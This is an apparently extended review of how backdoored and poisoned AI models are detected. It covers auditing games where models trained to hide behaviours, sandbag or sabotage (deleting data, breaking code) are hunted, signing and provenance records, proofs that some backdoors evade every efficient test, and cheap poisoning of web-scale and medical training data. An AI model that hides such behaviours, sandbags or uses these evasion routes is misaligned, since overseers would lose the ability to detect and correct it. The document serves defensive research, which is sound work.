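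The study has only one clean model of each size, so it does not show how much these ratios vary between honest training runs. It also has no model that was taught a harmless extra behaviour with the same number of additional examples. Such a model might have changed just as much, in which case the audit would flag it too. The audit requires the defender to know how the publisher trained the suspect model, and a publisher who has hidden a backdoor may lie about that.

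### When a truthfulness test does reveal a change

The fourth detector failed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the poisoned Qwen3-8B scored 55.6% and the clean version 55.3%. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, poisoned models of both sizes scored higher than clean ones. The only large gap was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the poisoned Qwen3-8B scored 7.7 points lower than the clean version, but the smaller model showed no similar gap.

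*ToxScreen*, by contrast, reports that backdoored models differed from matched clean ones by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, while average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made answers more negative raised it.

The most likely explanation is that the hidden behaviours were different. *ToxScreen* trained models to change the tone or content of their answers, which could affect how they respond to TruthfulQA's questions about popular myths. The SilentCall agents learnt to add a command while their written replies stayed the same, and TruthfulQA involves no commands.

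Some of the *ToxScreen* backdoors were also active without their triggers. Two of the models that stopped refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present complied with 23% and 45% of them without it. This could explain some of the lower scores but probably not the higher ones, because the models trained to be negative were rarely negative without the trigger.

*ToxScreen* compared many models, so the largest gap it found is likely to be larger than if it had compared only two. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Gaps of a few points are therefore unsurprising, but a 10-point gap is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions.

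A defender who has only the original model for comparison could not tell whether a large shift in TruthfulQA score came from a backdoor or from clean fine-tuning. *ToxScreen* suggests that an abnormal score can reveal tampering, but clean fine-tuning alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.7 points in the SilentCall study, more than the largest shift in *ToxScreen*.

Pallakonda and colleagues propose a different kind of test, which varies the model's context, tools and temperature and tests more intensively wherever its behaviour starts to change. Evaluators would judge the model by its actions and also examine its reasoning. The proposal does not settle how to build such a test.

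### Auditors who search for planted behaviours

Skilled auditors already work in this adaptive way. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and challenge other people to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its developers scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

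Anthropic later had AI agents repeat the exercise with tools similar to those of the human teams. A single investigation found the root cause 10% to 13% of the time, and combining findings from several raised the rate to 42%, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance, at least one in ten would find the root cause about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

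*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to it. The auditor was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the suspect model, change its instructions and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

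| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A helper model wrote the varied prompts for the three most successful tools. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than chat. In two thirds of the investigations where the auditor could have the model continue a text, it never tried. Petri's results sometimes led the auditor away from questions that would have worked. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads. The study used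 the first version of Petri, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 new scenarios, so the tool may work better now.

Access to activations helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the auditor found the scepticism in one of 16 investigations with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to regulation. But three other tools did better on the same model, and two of those did not need activations.

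In one of the behaviours, which closely resembled a backdoor, the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the models. When the models had to write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed to the trigger. With this method, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

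Success varied with how the researchers had trained the models, from an average of 51.3% in the easiest group to 22.2% in the hardest. Ten guesses per investigation is also generous, since a real auditor would have to follow up each one. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and stronger models may use the tools better.

*AuditBench* does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed clean models with others that deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models.

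In an Anthropic exercise in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They added two benign versions and gave a human auditor two hours to classify each of the five as a saboteur or benign. The auditor worked from about 2,100 Petri transcripts per model and classified all five correctly, which would happen by guessing once in 32 attempts. Capability benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, showed no significant difference between the models.

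The task was easier than finding a well-hidden backdoor, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Even so, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It almost always scored individual transcripts of sabotage correctly, but the other two saboteurs' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in minor ways. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

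## Records of where data and models came from

Even skilled auditors misjudge some models. Records kept during data collection, training and release provide a different kind of evidence, because they can show that something changed even if nobody knows what the change does.

### Hashes, signatures, manifests and build records

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, gives a code of 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a download's hash matches the published one, the user can be confident that the download is identical to the original file. The match does not show who published the hash or whether the original file was clean.

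A *digital signature* ties the file to a publisher, who holds a secret private key and gives everyone a matching public key. In one common method, RSA, the keys are numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7 and the file's hash is 4:

1. The publisher calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature.
2. The user downloads the file and the signature, and calculates the file's hash.
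3. The user calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.
4. The remainder equals the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the check would fail.

Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but anyone who steals the key can make valid signatures too.

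A *manifest* lists files with a hash for each. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a format in which the manifest covers every file in a model's repository, so one signature on the manifest protects them all, including the weights and settings. A dataset manifest can list every picture or document in the same way. It shows which items have changed since they were listed, but not whether they were safe at that time.

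A *signed build record* describes how a file was made. For a trained model, the system that ran the training signs the record, which can list the hashes of the dataset manifest, the training code, the starting model and the finished weights. This connects the model to its inputs, which a signature on the model alone does not do. But the signature proves only that the system produced the record, so a trainer who controls the system can leave a dataset off the list.

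### Datasets that change after publication

To avoid storage costs and legal problems, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the pictures may have changed by then. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and the next owner can put anything at the old addresses.

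Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. The researchers replaced only 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The researchers also bought some expired domain names and counted visitors without serving harmful content. In six months, they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They examined two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

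Publishing a hash of each picture with the list lets users detect this kind of change. The download program calculates the hash of each file it receives and discards any file that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that generated about three quarters of the traffic they had seen. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

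Publishing hashes does not help if nobody checks them. Two older collections of face pictures already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

Requiring an exact hash match also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites resize and re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the available images. A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but it does not reliably stop an attacker who designs an image to match.

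Hashes cannot reveal poison that was already in the data before the maintainer recorded them. Carlini and colleagues found an example in Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles for download. Editors usually undo vandalism, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the harmful version stays in it permanently. The snapshot's hash would still match, since the poison is part of the file. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit.

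Delaying the snapshot works better in this case. Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors had reversed about 50% of the bad edits in the study's data within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave about a fifth as many in the snapshot.

### Model signing and official guidance

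The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains the main public tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. The tool works with models of any format or size and lets publishers sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a free signing service.

With the signing service Sigstore, developers don't have to guard a private key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training program proves its identity to the service and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The service then stores the signature and certificate in a public log. A company that monitors this log can notice if an employee signs an unauthorised model in its name.

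OpenSSF says its format is now part of two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. It also says it has built a prototype with Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. However, the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the tool as alpha software, an early stage of development.

A signature is more useful than a hash displayed next to the download, because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems in July. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets. If the agent had done so, signatures made with keys stored outside the compromised systems would have exposed the change to anyone who checked them.

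A signature does not show how a publisher made a model. The GitHub user ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, lists two other kinds of record that can accompany a model. The first is a build record in the format of SLSA, a set of security levels for software. Level 1 requires a build record. At level 2, a hosted service creates and signs it, and at level 3 the service also keeps the signing key from the people whose build it runs. A higher level makes it harder to lie about which training job produced a model file, but it is not a judgement on the training data.

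The other record is a *bill of materials*, which lists a model's components, including its training datasets, the model it started from and the software it needs. If someone discovers poison in a dataset, these lists can show which models used that dataset. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's history but do not provide cryptographic verification of it. Even a signed list could be incomplete, so a bill of materials helps most when the publisher is honest and the poison came from somebody else.

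Two government publications recommend some of these measures but do not require them. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to record where their data came from, use hashes to check that it has not changed, and sign revisions they trust. It also discusses the attacks on web-scale datasets that Carlini and colleagues described. NIST's taxonomy of attacks recommends that dataset providers publish hashes and that users check them.

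### What public repositories record

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, only 14% of which disclosed their training datasets. For the rest, an outsider does not know which dataset's hashes to look for.

Many people run a third party's compressed copy of a model rather than the original release, and a signature on the original weights does not cover that copy. A signature from the third party would show who made the copy, but not that it came from the original weights. To check that, a user has to repeat the compression and get a file with the same hash.

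In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether publishers record enough for others to repeat a model's compression. In August 2026, they checked 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. For 148 of them, the original weights and any data used to guide the compression were available. But none recorded everything needed, because none fully described the software environment in which the compression ran.

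The figure is zero partly because the format has no field for this information. Some of the files can still be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the model's description page, they got an exact match for one. When they added two missing details, they matched seven on one common type of processor. The details were the precision used for each part of the model and a setting in the compiler that had built the compression program.

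The compiler setting matters because some programs round a multiplication before adding to it, while others round only at the end. With two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 is 0.09 if the program rounds only at the end, but 0.1 if it first rounds 1.69 to 1.7. Such differences change some of the compressed weights and can therefore change the hash of a rebuilt file, so a defender cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether anyone tampered with the file.

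Liu and Tsai found that turning off the combined calculation made the output identical on two types of processor for all four kinds of compression they compared. This had no measurable effect on quality in a test on one model. Publishers could therefore make compressed files much easier to check by using this setting and recording a few more details.

### Proving which data produced the weights

A build record lists the data that a trainer claims to have used. Repeating the whole training run to check the claim would take as much computation as the original, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to test whether the declared dataset produced the weights.

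*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the trainer saves a transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints that developers already save at intervals. A verifier then checks the transcript in three ways.

The first concerns the order of the data. The trainer must calculate a random seed from the hashes of all the examples, and a public program uses this seed to shuffle the data and set the initial weights. Changing one example changes the whole order, so if the trainer later declares a different dataset, its order will not match the checkpoints.

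The second check uses the fact that a model temporarily remembers what it has just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint with weights *W*, the verifier calculates

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where the loss is lower when the model predicts a text better. Suppose unseen text has an average loss of 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on a declared example falls from 3.2 to 2.9. Its *M* rises from 0 to 0.3, which suggests that the model trained on it between the two checkpoints. If most examples from that part of the training show no such rise, the trainer probably skipped them or invented the checkpoint.

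Finally, the verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the result with the recorded weights. Hardware noise normally causes small differences. This check is the most reliable but takes the most computation, so the verifier can run it on only a few segments. The first two checks, using 1% of the data, take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

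The memory check cannot detect undeclared additions, because the verifier does not know which extra examples to test. Choi and colleagues simulated such additions in a small model, GPT-2, with 18 checkpoints about 490 million tokens apart. When they added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of one segment between checkpoints, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the training for that segment confirmed the addition. But they say the method would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The 420,000 poisoned tokens in the 250-document study are less than 0.1% of one such segment and about a sixtieth of the smallest addition in this test.

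In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma check the training in much smaller steps. They attach a program to the training run that records every update to the weights. Each record contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. It also contains a hash of the previous record, so nobody can remove or replace a record without breaking the chain. The program waits until the trainer has committed to an update, then decides at random whether to repeat it and compare the results. It repeats about 1% of updates.

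Creating this record made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory for a model with 2 billion weights. Verifiers can check the finished record without repeating the training and can search it for particular texts. If someone identifies a poisoned document years later, they could find out whether the model trained on it.

If undeclared data affects *k* updates and the program repeats each update with a 1% chance, the chance of catching at least one is

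1 − 0.99*ᵏ*

The chance of detection is 92% for 250 affected updates but only about 10% for ten. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for any amount of data large enough for meaningful poisoning, but their tests spread the changes evenly over the run, so the result does not apply to data added in only a few updates. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs more poison when it is concentrated in fewer steps, which reduces this weakness but does not remove it. A developer could also repeat a larger share of updates, though this would slow training.

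The checking program runs on the trainer's own computers. The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot copy or modify its disguised code, which Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption. Their mathematical guarantees instead assume a cryptographically secure link between the programs, which would be slower.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for such trust. They let a trainer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data or the weights, which matters when the law restricts access to the data, as with patient records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the trainer first commits to a dataset and weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask further questions about the data. But these proofs still require a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes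 just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of the largest model in the 250-document study.

All these methods test whether the trainer declared the data honestly. If the poison is in the declared dataset, an honest trainer will pass every check and still produce a model with a backdoor.

### Which record exposes which change

The table shows what each record would reveal about four kinds of tampering, assuming that someone checks the record and that the signing keys are safe.

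| Event | Dataset manifest | Signature on the model | Signed build record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone poisons a web page before collection | No | No | No |
| Someone changes the dataset after collection | Yes | No | Yes, if it lists the hash of the data used |
| Someone swaps the weights after training | No | Yes, if the publisher has already signed them | Yes, if it lists the hash of the trained weights |
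| Someone alters the graph at export | No | Only if the change comes after signing | Only if a trusted party repeats the export |

In the first row, every record is accurate, but the page is still poisoned. The records can only help later, by showing which datasets included the page and which models were trained on it.

The result in the third row depends on when the publisher signs the weights. A publisher who signs as soon as training ends can detect a swap before release, but one who waits until release may sign the swapped weights without noticing.

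The last row is harder because exporting a model produces a new file with a new hash. Childress and colleagues describe tampered export tools that add dormant paths to a clean architecture while saving it. The publisher would then sign the altered file with a valid signature. Repeating the export with trusted tools should expose the change, although the defender may have to compare the two graphs if harmless differences also change the hash.

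A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the file has not changed since signing, but it does not show that the file is safe. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed the model that named Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and the signature would have been valid. It would have helped only users who noticed that the signer was not EleutherAI. If EleutherAI had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, its signature would also have been valid, and would have shown only that users had received the model EleutherAI released.

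## Proven limits on detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors evade every practical detector, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In one example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it.

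### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives a model and has to say whether it came from honest training or from an attacker. If *A* is the test, *h* an honestly trained model and *h̃* an altered one, the test's advantage is

|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = "altered"] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = "altered"]|

A test that flags 60% of altered models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1. Given equal numbers of each, it is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

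A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined using a number *n* that measures the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An advantage is negligible if, for every power *c*, it falls below 1/*nᶜ* once *n* is large enough. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/*n*² is not. At *n* = 100, 1/2ⁿ is below 10⁻³⁰.

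A benchmark is also a test in this sense. If altered models scored noticeably lower than unaltered ones, a tester could use the score to tell them apart. An undetectable backdoor must therefore leave benchmark scores practically unchanged.

### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability in three settings:

| What the tester can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
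| Ask the model questions | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Read the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Read the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |

If there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, then there are also secure digital signatures. For a tester who can only query the model, finding even one input on which the altered and original models disagree would then be provably as hard as forging a signature. A customer of a hosted service therefore has no practical way to find the backdoor. The researchers did not try to hide the backdoor from someone who can read the weights, and they say that such a person might notice it.

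Hiding a backdoor from a tester who can read the weights is much harder, and the proofs cover only simple networks whose hidden layer has random weights. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the altered numbers from properly generated ones, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider hard. This is either a lattice problem, which involves finding short distances in a regular grid of points with many dimensions, or sparse PCA, which means finding a small group of variables, hidden among many, that together vary slightly more than expected. Spectral signatures and similar methods cannot find these backdoors, because any method that did would also solve the hard problem.

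Anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker's change can work out the key to these hidden backdoors. In the lattice version, the key may give no advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model more effectively than those made with it.

### Why many real backdoors are still detectable

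Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible is too broad, because they did not show that attackers' usual methods produce undetectable backdoors. Their results for testers who can see the weights cover networks with a single hidden layer, while a large language model has dozens of layers, all of them trained. The theorems also assume that the tester has no trusted copy of the same model for comparison.

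The researchers thought that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved a related limit on poisoning. It applies when the model can learn the rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels of its training examples, and when those examples are of the same kind as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work.

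The proof relies on the fact that training a model to follow the rule is a way of learning the rule. If the attacker's model learned the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples, each marked as triggered or not, can repeat the training and get an equally good copy of the rule. An attacker therefore can't use examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from them.

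Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem concerns reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule from examples of triggered inputs. It does not help a defender notice the backdoor, because a defender whose model has never misbehaved has no such examples.

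### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result that backdoors can be undetectable, even to testers who have the weights, to deep networks trained by any method. The theorem requires honest developers to scramble their models before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. For language models, the proof also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

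Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. Developers do not obfuscate today's open-weight models in this way, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

Two papers from May 2026 deal with more ordinary models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* uses the hardness of sparse PCA to extend the argument to pre-trained models, whose weights do not follow a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that weight-based defences failed against its backdoor in modern classifiers, but it gives a formal proof only for an idealised case. Nobody has a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which a full proof would probably require.

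In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The network must meet three conditions:

- Its first layer consists of fixed random weights that compress the input into fewer numbers.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

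For any input, the owner of this backdoor can find a different input for which the model gives an unusually similar output. If standard lattice problems are hard, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently.

If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, no test has an advantage much above √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1, so a tester would be right about 55% of the time. This advantage is small but not negligible, and an efficient test can come close to the limit.

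Ordinary language models do not meet the conditions, because training changes their first layer. In networks that do, the trainer can also use the hidden secret legitimately, by revealing it to prove who made the model.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

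1. The attacker chooses an honest function that answers yes or no, and the distribution of its inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger, and on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

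The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the two cases look the same, and defence would be impossible. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the results do not directly apply to them.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its success depends on how flexible the possible functions are. The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every combination of answers. For example, rules that approve loan applicants whose income is above a cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. If the dimension is *d*, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to *d* × ε. The defence is therefore reliable only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in *d* inputs.

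A rarer backdoor is easier to detect. The defender learns the general rule from small random samples of the suspect function's own answers, predicts the answer for the input in question, and checks whether the function's answer matches. A rare backdoor hardly ever affects these samples, so the prediction is usually right.

This general method is too slow to be practical. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient program can learn the functions from examples. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

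For decision trees, a defender can count the questions on the path an input takes to its answer. Suppose a tree has at most 100 paths from its first question to an answer, and no path repeats a question. Suppose also that inputs are random, with yes and no equally likely for each question, independently of the others. A path with *k* questions then receives 1/2ᵏ of the inputs, so all paths with 15 or more questions together receive at most 100/2¹⁵ of the inputs, or 0.3%.

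Suppose the attacker can change the answer on at most one input in a billion. If the trigger's path had at most 14 questions in both the original and the altered tree, at most 28 questions would determine both answers. At least one input in 2²⁸, or about 268 million, would match the trigger on all of these questions, so its answer would change too. This exceeds the attacker's limit, so at least one of the two paths must have 15 or more questions. The trigger is random, so its path in the original tree is that long at most 0.3% of the time. Otherwise, the long path is in the altered tree.

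A defender who flags every input whose path has 15 or more questions will therefore miss the trigger at most 0.3% of the time and falsely flag at most 0.3% of normal inputs. Neural networks have no equally simple sign to check.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered how to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. They proved that further training may not work, because an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer would probably notice, since fine-tuning would have no effect. Another option is to add random noise to each input and average the answers. This works if the correct answers vary smoothly and the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

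*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some cases a defender can remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one. For linear functions, the defender ignores the model's answer to the input in question and calculates a new answer from the model's answers to random inputs.

Suppose the correct answer for a number *x* is 3*x* + 2, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 instead of 17 when *x* is 5. The defender knows only that the correct answers lie on a straight line. The defender picks two random inputs, say 2 and 4, and the model answers 8 and 14. The line through these points gives 17 at *x* = 5. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. If the defender repeats the calculation five times with fresh random inputs and takes the median, the result is wrong less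 than once in 10,000 times.

This process can amplify small errors. If the model had answered 7.9 and 14.1, each off by 0.1, the line would give 17.2, which is off by 0.2. In the basic theorem, errors can grow in proportion to the number of values in each input.

That theorem requires the correct answers to be close to a linear function and the inputs to be spread evenly over a known region without gaps or dents. The model must also be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a sample of correct answers. The attacker may control the model completely and choose its input, but cannot change the correct answers. Related theorems cover polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

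The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. The correct answers to questions people ask a chatbot follow no known formula of this kind, so the guarantees do not extend to chatbots.

### Assurances that depend on how a model was made

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection can rule out a backdoor in some networks, including some with only one hidden layer. A buyer who needs assurance that a model has no backdoor has to get it from control over how the model was made.

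That control has to cover the random numbers as well as the data and code. In the 2022 attacks that stay hidden from testers who have the weights, the trainer uses exactly the agreed data and method, so a signed build record listing only these would be accurate even though the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers, or the trainer could prove that it drew them fairly. Several organisations could also generate them together, with a method that works if at least one is honest. Choi and colleagues' rule for calculating the random seed from the training data also limits the trainer's choice of seed.

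These measures suit a buyer who specifies the training and pays someone else only to run it. If the supplier also chooses the data and the method, the backdoor could be in either, and fair random numbers would not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it as an open problem.

Access to the training process can also make detection easier. In Christiano and colleagues' proof that general programs have no efficient defence, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger. They suggest that the full training record, including the data, might similarly reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model. A developer who keeps the data and random seeds therefore lets auditors run checks that the weights alone do not allow.

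## Poisoning and tampering in medical AI

A hospital that buys an AI model is in much the same position as the bank that paid another company to train its loan model. The hospital rarely controls the data or the training, and it may have few cases of its own to test the model on.

### False articles in a public training set

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at New York University simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the news site TechSpot, The Pile mentions these topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents.

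The team sorted The Pile's 22 parts by how easily an outsider could have planted false text in them. The paper's supplement lists seven as vulnerable, including a crawl of the open web, the code-sharing site GitHub and YouTube subtitles. The team classed PubMed, a US government library of research papers, as stable. Most mentions of medical topics came from PubMed, but a significant number came from the web crawl. They also classed Wikipedia as stable because its editors correct most mistakes, although Carlini and colleagues had shown that a well-timed edit can end up in a published snapshot.

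The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles on half of the topics and kept the other half as controls. They then trained six models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the training text with false articles from one of the three fields. There was no trigger, so anyone who asked about an affected topic could get the altered behaviour. The researchers tested each model by having it continue passages about a topic's symptoms, risks or treatment from their opening words. Human reviewers judged whether hundreds of the resulting passages were harmful. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful text about medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

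In further experiments, the team used false articles about vaccines and reduced the share of poisoned training text. The smallest share that had a significant effect on a model with 4 billion weights was 0.001%, or one million of about 100 billion tokens. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Tangermann, quoting the paper in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, puts the effect at a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

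This figure almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points. If a fifth of a clean model's passages were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would be one percentage point, and reviewers would have needed to read more than 10,000 passages per model to detect it. TechSpot says that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. That figure may be the total share of bad answers instead of the increase, or it may come from a model of a different size.

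The evidence for the smallest dose is modest. Carew, a doctor who reviewed the study for JournalFeed, reports a P value of 0.038, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the poison had no effect. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset. The experiments with larger doses are better evidence that false articles can change a model's medical advice.

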